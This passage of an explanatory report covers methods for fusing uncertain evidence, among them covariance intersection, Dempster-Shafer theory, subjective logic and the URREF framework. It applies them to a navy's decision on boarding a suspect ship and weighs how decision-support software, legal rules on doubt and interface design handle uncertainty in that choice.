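Here x₁ and x₂ are the two estimated positions, x is the fused position, and ω is a number between 0 and 1 that the system sets to make P as small as possible. If both variances are 4, the fused variance is 4 whatever ω is. The method does not reduce the variance, because the second estimate may be a copy of the first. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) shows that if the variances are 1 and 4, the method keeps the better estimate.

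Covariance intersection is more useful when the estimates are precise in different directions. Suppose one vessel's estimate has a variance of 1 from east to west and 9 from north to south, and the other's has the reverse. Covariance intersection gives 1.8 in both directions, which reduces the total variance from 10 for either vessel alone to 3.6. The formula for independent errors gives 0.9 in both directions, but only covariance intersection guarantees that the stated variance is no smaller than the true one when the errors may be correlated. Forsling and colleagues note that this guarantee holds only if the input variances are not too small, so the method cannot correct for a sensor whose reported variance is too low.

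*Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, by Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues, proves that no method can guarantee a tighter bound than covariance intersection for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown. A tighter bound may be possible with three or more. The main complaint about covariance intersection is that it is too cautious. *State Estimation* (2026) points out that it treats the estimates as if they overlapped completely and ignores any independent information they contain. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) describes the difference between the two answers as what is lost by not knowing the correlation, and so as a reason to measure it. According to *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (2024), methods for partly known overlap were still an active subject of research.

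Engineers can also reduce the overlap at its source. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that, where possible, systems exchange the differences between each sensor's measurements and the tracker's predictions, since these are closer to independent than finished estimates are. It also recommends comparing actual errors with those the stated variances imply. If the actual errors are persistently larger, the system may be counting the same information twice, though a timing fault can have the same effect.

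The watch can't run such a check because it lacks the many repeated measurements that a tracker has. An honest report on the ship may be that the chance is 91% if the sources are independent and 30% if they all come from the drone pictures. The watch could then ask the officer where the source got the story.

### Dempster-Shafer theory

Bayes' rule needs a base rate and a likelihood ratio for every source, and sometimes there is no good basis for either. Arthur Dempster began developing an alternative in 1967, and Glenn Shafer extended it in 1976. *Metaprobability and Dempster-Shafer in Evidential Reasoning* (2013) describes the theory as a generalization of probability rooted in upper and lower probabilities. The theory lets a source give part of its support to a set of answers without dividing it among them. This support is called mass, written m, and the masses from one source add up to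 1.

Suppose the image evidence gives a mass of 0.6 to "cargo", 0.1 to "no cargo" and 0.3 to "cargo or no cargo", which means "don't know". Two figures then describe each answer A:

- belief in A: the total mass on sets that lie wholly inside A
- plausibility of A: the total mass on sets that overlap A

Belief in cargo is 0.6 and its plausibility is 0.9. The difference of 0.3 is the weight of evidence that is compatible with cargo but doesn't specifically support it. A single probability of 75% would not show this difference.

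Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying every mass from one with every mass from the other. Each product goes to the answers that the two sets have in common. If they have none, the product counts as conflict, K. The rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest so that it adds up to 1:

m(A) = [1 / (1 − K)] × Σ m₁(B) × m₂(C)

The sum covers all pairs of sets B and C whose overlap is exactly A. Suppose the record evidence gives 0.5 to cargo, 0.2 to no cargo and 0.3 to "don't know". The products add up to 0.63 for cargo, 0.11 for no cargo, 0.09 for "don't know" and 0.17 for conflict. Dividing by 0.83 gives a belief in cargo of 0.76 and a plausibility of 0.87. The gap between the two has narrowed from 0.3 to 0.11.

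The theory does not protect against double counting, because its combination rule also assumes independent sources. If a report that gives 0.6 to cargo and 0.4 to "don't know" enters the system twice, the belief in cargo rises to 0.84.

### Zadeh's example

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, raised the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in 1979. In one version of his example, two doctors diagnose the same patient. One gives 90% to meningitis and 10% to a tumour, and the other gives 90% to concussion and 10% to a tumour. They agree only on the tumour, so the conflict between them is 0.99. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales the remaining 0.01 up to 1. The result is certainty that the patient has a tumour, which both doctors thought unlikely. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009) generalises the example, showing that the result is the same however small the doctors' two percentages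 for the tumour are, as long as both are above zero.

Other rules use the same products but treat the conflict differently. *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* compares several of them:

| Rule | Tumour | Where the other 0.99 goes |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 1 | Discarded |
| Yager | 0.01 | "Don't know" |
| Smets | 0.01 | Kept as conflict; the truth may not be on the list |
| Dubois and Prade | 0.01 | 0.81 to "meningitis or concussion", the rest to the other two pairs |

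Any of the last three outputs gives a decision-maker a better warning than "tumour, 100%". None of them identifies the patient's illness, but the evidence is not enough to identify it.

The dispute over the example took place mainly in the 1980s and early 1990s, although several of its papers went online only in 2013. Zadeh thought that some evidence should not be combined. In *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Zadeh and Ralescu (2013) picture the evidence as a table with a row for each individual and a column for each source. They allow two sources to be combined only if the table can be filled in so that no row contradicts itself. If one source makes two-thirds of the ships tankers and one-third fishing vessels, and the other reverses those shares, some row must contradict itself. Yen (2013), in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, built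 a different table, with conditional masses, to which this objection does not apply. The two approaches differ on what a mass means. Zadeh's table suits shares of a population, but it would rule out many ordinary disagreements between two witnesses describing one ship.

Bayesians reply more simply that the zeros cause the trouble. Each doctor has declared the other's diagnosis impossible. If both are right, only the tumour is left, and Bayes' rule with equal base rates also makes it certain. If each doctor instead gives the other's diagnosis a 1% chance, and lowers their own preferred diagnosis by the same amount, the probability of a tumour falls from 100% to 36%. With 2% it falls to 22%. On this view, the example shows the danger of entering a zero that nobody believes, and the same danger arises when software rounds a small softmax score down to zero.

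Defenders of Dempster's rule reply similarly that they would first check the conflict and then discount the sources, which means moving part of each source's mass to "don't know". Moving 10% of each doctor's mass gives about 41% each for meningitis and concussion, 13% for a tumour and 5% for "don't know". *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* rejects this as a repair after the fact, because no theory determines in advance how much conflict is too much. In *DSmT*, Dezert and Smarandache, who are promoting a rival theory, likewise dismiss a reply by Haenni because he solved a modified version of the example. By contrast, *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule* (2013) describes Shafer's 1984 answer to Zadeh as convincing.

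The rule does what its assumptions imply, as its defenders say. But a fusion layer runs without anyone checking each combination, and it will sometimes receive two confident, incompatible reports. Whichever rule the engineers choose, the layer should report the degree of conflict along with the combined result. A conflict of 0.99 means that at least one source is wrong or that the two are describing different things, such as two ships using the same name.

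### Subjective logic

Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang of the University of Oslo developed, keeps track of how much evidence lies behind a probability. An opinion about a claim has three parts that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. The formulas are those of an evidential network with two labels, except that counted cases take the place of the network's output. With r favourable cases and s unfavourable ones, b is r / (r + s + 2) and u is 2 / (r + s + 2). The probability also depends on the base rate, a:

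probability = b + a × u

Suppose 8 of one informant's 10 earlier reports proved true, and 80 of another's 100. With a base rate of 50%, the opinions that their next report is true are:

| Record | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 75% |
| 80 of 100 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 79% |

The probabilities are close, but new evidence would change them by very different amounts. If each informant's next five reports proved false, the probability would drop to 53% for the informant with the short record, but only to 76% for the other. Counted cases are a sounder basis for an opinion than an evidential network's output, because a network can output 80 units of "evidence" without having been trained on 80 relevant cases.

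An engineer must still choose how to fuse two opinions. If two analysts have each checked ten different reports from the same informant and found eight true, the engineer can add their counts to get 16 true reports out of 20, and the uncertainty falls from 0.17 to 0.09. If both checked the same ten reports, the engineer should average the opinions, and the uncertainty stays at 0.17. As with the two tracking formulas, the choice depends on knowing where the evidence came from. Jøsang discussed how to choose the operator that fits the situation in a 2018 paper for a special issue of the *Journal of Advances in Information Fusion*.

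A Bayesian can express all of this with a probability distribution over the unknown rate. If every possible rate is treated as equally likely at the start, then after 8 true reports out of 10 the distribution has a mean of 75% and a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. After 80 out of 100, the mean is 79% and the standard deviation is 4 points. These means match the probabilities in the table, so Bayesians say that the new formalism adds only notation. That is largely true in this example, but a convenient notation is useful if it makes engineers pass on the amount of evidence along with the probability.

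The argument for Bayesian fusion is stronger where good data exist. Its output is meant to match observed frequencies, so the watch can compare it with a decision threshold. Blasch, Jøsang and colleagues (2014), in *URREF Self-Confidence in Information Fusion Trust*, cite a proof that Dempster's rule is incompatible with probabilities understood as frequencies. A belief of 0.76 from Dempster's rule therefore does not mean that 76 of 100 such ships carry the cargo. Dempster-Shafer theory is more attractive for testimony, where a witness may rule out some answers but know nothing about the rest, and the witness's error rate is unknown.

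### Comparing the methods

Engineers had no agreed way to compare these formalisms, so the International Society of Information Fusion set up a working group after a conference in 2011. The group developed the Uncertainty Representation and Reasoning Evaluation Framework (URREF), described in detail in the *Journal of Advances in Information Fusion*. URREF provides a structured vocabulary and a set of criteria, but it does not score the formalisms or identify the best one.

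The framework divides fusion into steps that an evaluator can examine separately. The system turns a report into a mathematical form, such as a probability or a set of masses, then combines it with others and applies a decision rule. The output may be "soft", such as a whole distribution, or "hard", a single label with no measure of doubt. The criteria cover the quality of the sources, how much the chosen form can express, the reasoning, and the output. The framework also covers how the system presents uncertainty to its users and how this affects their decisions.

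The group tried the criteria on a case similar to the watch's. A coastal station has lost the identification signal of a fishing vessel and must decide which of two unidentified tracks it is, using radar, cameras, satellite radar and a report from the captain of a passing cargo ship. The comparison showed that the two main rules use different kinds of information. Bayes' rule uses general knowledge, such as how often a radar misjudges length, while Dempster's rule combines uncertain statements about the particular case. A designer who has only one of these kinds of information has a reason to prefer the rule that uses it.

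Jousselme and Pallotta ran six basic methods on ship data in the *Journal of Advances in Information Fusion*. They extracted eight usual routes from identification signals recorded off La Spezia, Italy, in early 2013. The test set had 95 normal track segments of five points each, and 275 that they had altered by moving the ship off its route, raising its speed or reversing its direction. Each method compared the routes with a segment's position, course and speed, and with the ship's length and type.

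| Method | Normal tracks accepted | Altered tracks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the typical route | 100% | 100% |
| Distance, allowing for how features vary together | 100% | 91% |
| Bayes' rule | 100% | 64% |
| Weighted average of probabilities | 21% | 97% |
| Belief functions in place of the Bayesian probabilities | 100% | 64% |
| Belief functions, with conflict as the alarm | 77% | 76% |

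The Bayesian method missed about 100 of the 275 altered tracks, and its stated uncertainty before each decision was low. Jousselme and Pallotta warn that a decision-maker could misread this apparent confidence. This result is probably largely due to the set-up, in which the method spread its probability over the eight known routes and raised an alarm only if no route stood out. A ship on none of these routes can still fit one much better than the others. Replacing the probabilities with belief functions did not change the number of altered tracks caught.

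A Bayesian would add "none of these routes" as a ninth possibility, with its own base rate and likelihoods, so the result is evidence more against a closed list than against Bayes' rule. Locher and Costa treat whether a fusion system assumes its list of answers is complete as a main consideration for the uncertainty of its output. The simplest method's perfect score is also weak evidence of its merit. Jousselme and Pallotta note that their alterations mostly shifted tracks away from where they had been, which is exactly what a distance measures. The weighted average did badly, but its main strength is tolerating unreliable sources, and the test had none.

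URREF's breadth also makes it hard to use. In *Assessing uncertainty handling representations of HLIF systems with URREF*, Locher and Costa count 26 criteria and say that practitioners have trouble seeing where in a system each one applies. A team building a product for the watch would probably learn more from running its candidate methods on past boardings, with some duplicate reports added.

### Where systems lose doubt

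Even a good fusion rule can use only the information it receives, and information is most often lost when one layer applies a cut-off before passing its result to the next. The image model's ratio of 8 is an average over all the ships it flags. Suppose 40% of ships with the cargo and 1% of those without it score above 0.9, while another 40% of ships with the cargo and 9% of those without it score between the cut-off and 0.9. A high score then has a ratio of 40, and a lower one a ratio of about 4.4. Starting from the base rate, the chance of cargo is 68% for a ship with a high score and 19% for one with a lower score. The fusion layer receives the same flag for both ships and computes 30% for each.

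A cut-off also discards information about the ships that the model does not flag. The absence of a flag is evidence against cargo, with a ratio of 20% to 90%, or 0.22. If the image model had examined this ship and not flagged it, combining that result with the other two sources would give a 22% chance of cargo. A fusion layer that receives nothing from the image model, and so leaves it out, would compute 56%. The input to the fusion layer therefore needs to show whether the image model found nothing or never examined the ship.

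Keeping only the top label can remove the right answer. Suppose a camera's scores for a vessel are 0.45 for tanker, 0.40 for cargo ship and 0.15 for fishing vessel, and a radar's are 0.15, 0.40 and 0.45. If each sensor passes on only its top label, the results are "tanker" and "fishing vessel", which contradict each other. If the sensors are independent and well calibrated, and the three types are equally common, multiplying the full scores gives a 54% chance of a cargo ship. Davidovic suspects that older battlefield systems use an even cruder method, showing only the most confident sensor's output, perhaps with a count of how many others agree. Such a count would also give a repeated report the same weight as a new one.

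Double counting is hard to detect when provenance, the record of where information came from, is missing. Forsling and colleagues note that when vehicles, ground stations and satellites all exchange processed estimates, it soon becomes impossible to track which sensor obtained what. A smaller system can keep this record. *Using T-norm Based Uncertainty Calculi in a Naval Situation Assessment Application* (Bonissone, 2013) describes a 1980s prototype that General Electric tested in a simulator. For every value, such as a ship's class, the prototype stored upper and lower bounds on certainty, measures of ignorance and consistency, and the source of the evidence.

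The prototype also let users choose how to combine conclusions according to how they were related. If two rules each support a conclusion with a certainty of 0.6, the result is 0.6 when one rule includes the other, 0.84 when they are unrelated and 1 when they cover mutually exclusive cases. Users had to enter the relationship by hand. Bonissone planned to automate the choice with further rules, but to write them, someone would have needed to know how the evidence overlapped. Storing the doubt was feasible even on the computers of the time, but finding out how the sources are related is harder.

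Doubt is also lost when one model's uncertain output is fed into another as fact. The ship calculation assumes that the ship in the pictures is the ship in the records. If the chance of a correct match is only 50%, the record flag is much weaker evidence, because it may concern another vessel. About 12.5% of all ships on the route have such a flag, so the ratio becomes (0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 12.5%) / (0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 12.5%), or 3.2 instead of 6. The three sources together then give 84%, not 91%. If the matching software passes on only the ship's name, the fusion layer cannot make this correction.

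Small doubts of this kind build up over a long chain of models. If four models run in sequence and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four are right in only 66% of cases. A display that shows only the last model's 90% omits the doubt from the first three.

Language models add a new way to lose doubt. Davidovic describes how an agent, a language model that plans steps and uses other software, might fuse battlefield data. One part of the agent writes a sentence about the situation, for example that the unit is tracking trucks driving off-road, and passes it to the next part without a probability that later steps could revise. The next part uses the sentence to decide that a radar reading of 45 mph and a camera reading of 38 mph belong to the same truck. If there are two trucks, the merged track doesn't show that the readings disagreed, and all later steps inherit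 the error.

Summaries can lose the conditions on an estimate just as easily. "The chance of cargo is 91% if the three sources are independent, which we have not confirmed" can become "three sources indicate that the ship is carrying prohibited cargo". Only the first version would lead the watch to question the officer. Even a careful summary loses precision if it turns 72% into "likely", which covers 55% to 80% in American usage. A further independent report with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise the bottom of that range to 83% and the top to 94%.

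Davidovic also acknowledges that a language model could detect when a drone's count of vehicles, a patrol's mention of a "small convoy" and an intercepted request for fuel do not match, and treat the mismatch itself as significant. Older software would average the figures or discard some of them. An agent built on such a model could also send another sensor when confidence is low. She nevertheless concludes that militaries cannot justifiably use these agents for data fusion in lethal operations, because the software would take over the interpreting that human judgement requires. She bases her argument on how the agents work and gives no measurements of how often they drop or preserve a caveat. She also says it is unclear how far such systems have progressed in practice.

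Engineers can measure how well a particular system keeps doubt by changing only the doubt in its inputs. They could give it the same reports twice, labelled "confirmed" the first time and "unconfirmed, possibly from the same source" the second, and see whether the final estimate changes. The vision-language models in the previous section often failed a similar test, since their confidence hardly changed when their description of the image changed. A fusion system that fails the test will give the watch the same figure for a well-supported case and a rumour, however carefully the screen displays it.

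## The case for showing uncertainty in a recommendation, and the case against

The software needs a decision threshold to turn the fusion layer's estimate into a recommendation. The threshold depends on how much harm would come from boarding an innocent ship (a false alarm) and from letting a ship with the cargo go (a miss).

### The decision threshold

Let p be the chance of cargo, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. The expected loss, meaning the average cost over many such cases, is:

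- if the watch boards: (1 − p) × F
- if it lets the ship go: p × M

Boarding has the lower expected loss when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M. Rearranging this gives the decision threshold:

board if p > F / (F + M)

A wrongful boarding could injure people and start a quarrel with the country whose flag the ship flies. If the navy judges this to be four times as bad as missed cargo, F is 4 and M is 1, so the threshold is 80%. Values of 8 and 2 would give the same threshold, so the navy needs only the ratio. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, made the same point about any choice between two actions.

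The chance of cargo is 91% if the three sources are independent and 72% if the human source only repeats the imagery. With a threshold of 80%, the watch should board at 91% and let the ship go at 72%. A screen that shows only "board" hides that the advice depends on an assumption nobody has confirmed. It also hides the judgement behind the threshold about how bad a needless boarding is compared with a missed cargo. An officer who thought the two mistakes equally bad would have a threshold of 50% and would board either way.

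### What a check is worth

The watch could ask the officer who runs the source where the story came from. Suppose that, on current evidence, the report is equally likely to be independent or only to repeat the imagery. The chance of cargo is then about 81%, halfway between the two estimates. Boarding has an expected loss of about 0.75, compared with about 0.81 for letting the ship go, so the watch should board if it has to act at once.

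If the watch first asks whether the report is independent, it will board if the answer is yes, with an expected loss of 0.36, and let the ship go if the answer is no, with an expected loss of 0.72. The average is 0.54, which is 0.21 lower than if it decides without asking. This reduction is the value of information, the most that a fully reliable answer is worth. It equals about a fifth of the harm of missed cargo, and an answer that might be wrong is worth less.

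A check has no value for this decision if none of its possible results would change the decision. If missed cargo were four times as bad as a wrongful boarding, the threshold for boarding would be 20%. Even if the source and the record flag both repeated the imagery, the chance of cargo would be 30%, and the watch should still board. A warning about shared sources would only delay the boarding. So the argument for showing doubt is strongest when the plausible estimates lie on both sides of the threshold.

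### Who decides how sure is sure enough

Large organisations cannot pass all their evidence up to the people in charge. Instead, someone draws a conclusion from the evidence and passes on only the conclusion. March and Simon (1993) call this "uncertainty absorption" in *Organizations*, first published in 1958. The recipient then has little means of judging whether the conclusion is right, and whoever drew it gains influence over the decision. With a fusion system, some of that influence goes to the engineers who chose the cut-offs, perhaps years earlier and without this kind of ship in mind. Some absorption is unavoidable, because a commander has no time to examine every radar return. The practical issue is whether the watch can still find out about a doubt that would change its decision.

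Absorbing uncertainty also involves a value judgement. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their work, although evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. They must therefore decide whether it is probable enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. He would want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk, a name that Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk*, traces to a phrase of Carl Hempel's.

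On this reasoning, a model that labels a ship "prohibited cargo" whenever its score passes 0.5 has a value judgement built into it. Even if the score is a well-calibrated probability, that cut-off is right only if a false alarm and a miss are equally bad. The engineers may have chosen 0.5 because it was the default.

One reply is that scientists, or fusion systems, should report the probability and leave the decision to someone else. Rudner answered that reporting a probability of 91% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 91%, which again requires a judgement that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey nevertheless developed the reply into a full position, in which scientists assign probabilities and do not accept hypotheses. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. The same probability that the batch is safe might justify giving the vaccine to pet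 monkeys but not to children, and the hypothesis does not include who will receive it. The estimate for the ship is similar, since the navy could use it to decide on a boarding or just to choose where to send the drone next, and no single cut-off suits both uses.

Jeffrey was not fully satisfied with his own position, and philosophers still disagree about Rudner's. A later critique, *Epistemic Virtues*, argues that Rudner's paper does not establish its conclusion. The watch does not need to settle this dispute. Rudner is right that someone decided a likelihood ratio of 4 was good enough for the human source. But a screen that shows 91%, the assumptions behind it and the threshold hides far less of the judgement than one that shows only "board". Rudner himself wanted scientists to state their value judgements openly, because otherwise they would make them haphazardly.

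The economist Charles Manski makes a related complaint about "incredible certitude" in policy analysis, his phrase for exact predictions that rest on assumptions nobody has good reason to believe, such as a single figure for what a new law will cost over ten years. Stronger assumptions make conclusions more precise but less credible. The watch's 91% rests on such an assumption, and without it the watch can give only a range of 72% to 91%.

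### Legal rules on doubt

The law of armed conflict deals with the same problem in decisions where mistakes can kill. *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires armed forces, when in doubt, to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not.

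These rules apply to the watch only by analogy. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence, so the rules do not cover a peaceful boarding, and they mainly protect people and objects on land. For military operations at sea, the Protocol separately requires all reasonable precautions to avoid civilian deaths and damage to civilian objects.

The Protocol does not state how much doubt is too much. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that attacks can be lawful despite some doubt, since a stricter rule would contradict how states have long behaved. Under the British manual, the presumption applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment of the available information, and it does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (2025), another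 state takes all feasible precautions, then weighs any remaining doubt against the consequences of not attacking. The United States is not a party to the Protocol and used to reject such a presumption in its manual, partly for fear that fighters would exploit it. The new text, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, directs commanders to presume protection unless the available information indicates a military target.

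Schmitt and Schauss propose a formula that is close to the decision threshold. They compare the value of the effect an attacker wants with the harm to civilians if the target is not what it seems, and multiply each by its probability. In simplified form, an attack is justified if

P × N × V > (1 − P) × H

Here P is the probability that the attacker has identified the target correctly, V is the value of the desired effect, and H is the harm of hitting civilians by mistake. N measures how closely destroying the target is linked to the desired effect. The simplified version assumes that the weapon is equally likely to work whether or not the identification is right. If N is 1 and H is four times V, the attacker needs a probability above 80%, as the watch does. If N is 0.5, for example because the enemy would soon replace a dead commander, the required probability rises to 89%. Schmitt and Schauss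 warn against applying the formula mechanically, because nobody can measure these values precisely.

Taken literally, the formula would also permit some disturbing attacks. If the target were worth more than nine times the harm of a mistake, a 10% chance of having identified it correctly would be enough. Adil Haque, whose work Schmitt and Schauss discuss, argues that whatever the target's military value, the evidence that a person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that the person is a civilian. He believes killing an innocent person is morally worse than failing to stop someone who may kill. Schmitt and Schauss reject his approach as importing ideas from outside the law, although they too rule out attacks based on speculation. If Haque is right, a commander needs to know the chance that the identification is wrong as a separate figure, not just whether the formula favours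 attacking.

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that the duty to verify targets applies at every stage of using these systems, including when setting the probability threshold above which they propose a target. In one of his examples, a strict rule selects only people who show every feature in a profile. Of the people it selects, 99% are real targets, but it misses half of all real targets. A looser rule would find more targets but also wrongly select more civilians. He considers a precaution feasible, and therefore required, if its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage. Commanders cannot weigh the two if the software's supplier has fixed the threshold without telling them.

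None of these rules requires a screen to show a probability. But an officer who sees only "confirmed target" cannot notice the doubt that is supposed to trigger the presumption.

### How a constrained recommendation can carry doubt

The watch's software could recommend boarding the ship and still make its doubts plain. Its screen might show:

- the permitted actions in order of expected loss: board (0.75), then let the ship go (0.81)
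- the estimate next to the threshold: 81% against 80%
- what would change the answer: if the human source only repeats the drone pictures, let the ship go
- the most useful check: ask the officer where the source got the story
- links to the pictures, the shipping record and the human report
- "insufficient evidence" as a possible answer, when no action has a strong enough case

In *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026) at Brazil's Aeronautics Institute of Technology propose a design with several of these parts. A coordinating language model divides a request among specialised ones. A person must approve any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems before it takes effect. The software presents its threat estimate with the chain of evidence behind it. For planning decisions, it also lists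 the strengths, weaknesses and assumptions of each alternative.

The design is still a concept. Braga and colleagues propose to test a prototype by comparing its recommendations with experts' choices and measuring how often people override it and how long they take to approve. A low override rate would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that the advice was good or that people had stopped checking it. Links to evidence are also limited, because the watch could open all three of its sources without discovering that they share an origin.

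Jain, Khurana and colleagues (2026), in *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, focus on the assumptions that decide the action, which they call load-bearing premises. Each premise has a status, such as "contested" or "committed". The software blocks an action until all its load-bearing premises are committed, unless an expert overrides the block and the software records the risk. To keep the display small, it shows only the premise in dispute, the evidence against it, what changes if it is false, and one or two ways forward. It chooses checks by the value of information, so it would ask about the human source only if the answer could change the decision to board.

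In Jain and colleagues' worked example, a physics student scores 85% on practice drills but cannot explain the idea behind them, so the software recommends that the teacher give a short test of understanding before the student moves on. A teacher can give such a test the next day, but the watch may never find out what its source overheard. If the software blocks every action that rests on an unsettled premise, officers will probably get used to overriding it. Jain and colleagues predict faster decisions of equal quality and fewer wrong acceptances, but have not tested this.

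Software can also withhold a recommendation when it has little basis for one. Oktenli argues in *Military AI* that a confidence figure of 87% is meaningful in the conditions for which engineers have validated a system, but almost meaningless in a case unlike any the system has processed, although the two look identical on a screen. He wants systems to show those conditions with every confidence figure. When a case falls outside them, or confidence is too low for the stakes, authority should shift from the system to the person. With a constrained recommendation, a person already has to approve the action, so the software would stop proposing one and present the evidence instead, perhaps to a more senior officer. This works only if the software can detect unfamiliar cases, which the warning scores tested on radar images of ships did not do reliably.

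More generally, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) advises commanders to decide when, where and in what context their staff may use such software, to be ready to change its settings as their tolerance for risk changes, and to make sure operators have the right training. For the watch, this means a commander should be able to see and change the 80% threshold.

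### The case against

All of this gives the watch more to read, and sometimes there is no time to read it. A crew under missile attack may have only seconds to respond. Because failing to stop a missile could sink their ship, the threshold for firing may be so low that almost any plausible estimate exceeds it, and seeing the estimate wouldn't help the crew. But a check can still be worthwhile under time pressure. Suppose the merchant ship might slip away while the watch waits to hear from the officer. With the original costs, asking first is still better unless the chance of it escaping is above about 76%, because letting it go is the less serious mistake.

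Armed forces also create some of the time pressure themselves. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a party cannot use lack of time as an excuse if it deliberately shortened the time for verifying targets. This argument applies to an army that adopted AI in order to strike faster, but not to a crew whose enemy sets the pace.

Even with enough time, people can attend to only so much. Chung and Wark (2016), in *Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support*, a review for the Australian defence department, list eleven kinds of uncertainty, including how old a report is, how it reached the user and whether it agrees with others. A map that showed all eleven for forty ships would be unreadable. They warn that marks meant to show doubt can hide the information, and they cite an experiment in which adding a written confidence label to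 a symbol made target identification worse. Showing only the doubts that could change the action would avoid most of the clutter. But the software would then select which doubts to show, and it cannot show one it has failed to detect, so any display short enough to use would still involve some uncertainty absorption.

Numbers can also look more exact than they are, which is why PHIA prefers words. The 91% depends partly on the likelihood ratio of 4 that one officer gave the human source. If that ratio were 2, the chance would be 83%. If the ratio stayed at 4 but the base rate were 2% instead of 5%, the chance would be just under 80%, and the watch should let the ship go. A watch shown only the 91% could therefore trust it too much.

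The problem is worse for plans and for predictions of what an enemy will do. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a study for the US Army War College, points out that a plan can fail even if it was the best one available, or succeed even if it rested on a false pattern. Engineers therefore cannot test the software's confidence in its plans the way they can test its recognition of tanks. Pfaff still wants systems to show uncertainty, but here a list of assumptions may be less misleading than a percentage.

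For the ship, it is better to show how far the estimate moves when the doubtful inputs change than to hide the figure, because hiding it does not make it more accurate. The watch can see from the range, just under 80% to 91%, that its decision depends on the base rate.

Another objection is that people weigh probabilities badly. According to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, people tend to give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. If an officer treats 91% as 75%, the watch will let the ship go, with an expected loss of 0.91 instead of 0.36. The watch would have done better to follow a recommendation to board that showed no probability. On this view, the navy should agree in advance on the loss to assign to each kind of mistake and let the software apply the threshold consistently, rather than ask a tired officer to redo the calculation by instinct.

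This argument is strong if the estimate is accurate, the right people have set the costs, and the software has all the information that the watch has. In practice the watch will often know something the software does not. Suppose the ship's captain radios an explanation that is half as likely if the cargo is aboard as if it is not. An estimate of 91% would fall to 83%, and the watch should still board, but an estimate of 81% would fall to 69%, and it should not. An officer who sees only "board" cannot tell these cases apart and has to either ignore the captain or overrule the machine by guesswork. Experiments are needed to show whether people given the figure combine it well with what they know. Asking which display they prefer is not enough, since Chung and Wark found that preferences do not necessarily match performance.

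Finally, showing uncertainty may dilute responsibility. If every recommendation carries a warning, the supplier can always say that it warned the user, and the officer can say that the system rated the boarding as likely to be right. The warnings then protect the supplier and the officer but not the people on the ship. Oktenli sees the opposite danger in showing a confidence figure alone. The record shows that a person approved the action, but if that person could not interpret the figure, the machine in effect made the decision.

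What the officer could see also affects how others judge the decision afterwards. The Department of Defense describes military decisions as based on good-faith assessments of the information available at the time. If the software did not display a serious doubt, the officer has a good defence, and investigators may find nobody else to hold responsible. Displaying the doubt makes the officer answerable for ignoring it, but that is fair only if the officer had time to read it and the authority to reject the recommendation. The navy would also need a record of who set the threshold and who approved the fusion rule, because the officer on watch controlled neither.

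### Abstaining and ranking

Software can avoid some of these problems by abstaining, which means giving no recommendation when the evidence is weak. Abstaining has a cost of its own, because someone still has to do something about the ship. Suppose the watch can follow it to port and have the authorities search it there, at a cost of 0.5 whether or not the cargo is aboard. The expected losses for the four cases in the previous section are then:

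| How the sources are related | Chance of cargo | Board | Let go | Follow | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three are independent | 91% | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.50 | Board |
| The source only repeats the imagery | 72% | 1.13 | 0.72 | 0.50 | Follow |
| The record flag comes from the source's tip | 63% | 1.49 | 0.63 | 0.50 | Follow |
| The source and the record flag both repeat the imagery | 30% | 2.81 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Let go |

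Following is best when the probability is between 50% and 87.5%. In that range the software could report "insufficient evidence to board or release" and leave out the percentage. This message is easy to understand and doesn't imply precision. But the limits of the range depend on the same cost judgements as the threshold, so someone with authority has to set them. If the cost of following rose, for example because the warship was needed elsewhere, the range would shrink. Above a cost of 0.8, following would never be the best choice.

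Abstention also passes the hardest cases to people who may have no better evidence than the software had. Wolf doubts that an operator could retrace a complex classification in the time a military operation usually allows, and suggests that the operator check a feature the software has not used. For example, the watch could check whether the ship is riding lower in the water than its declared load would explain. The screen should also suggest such a check when the software abstains. It must also show that the software has abstained, because an operator could take silence to mean that the ship is innocent.

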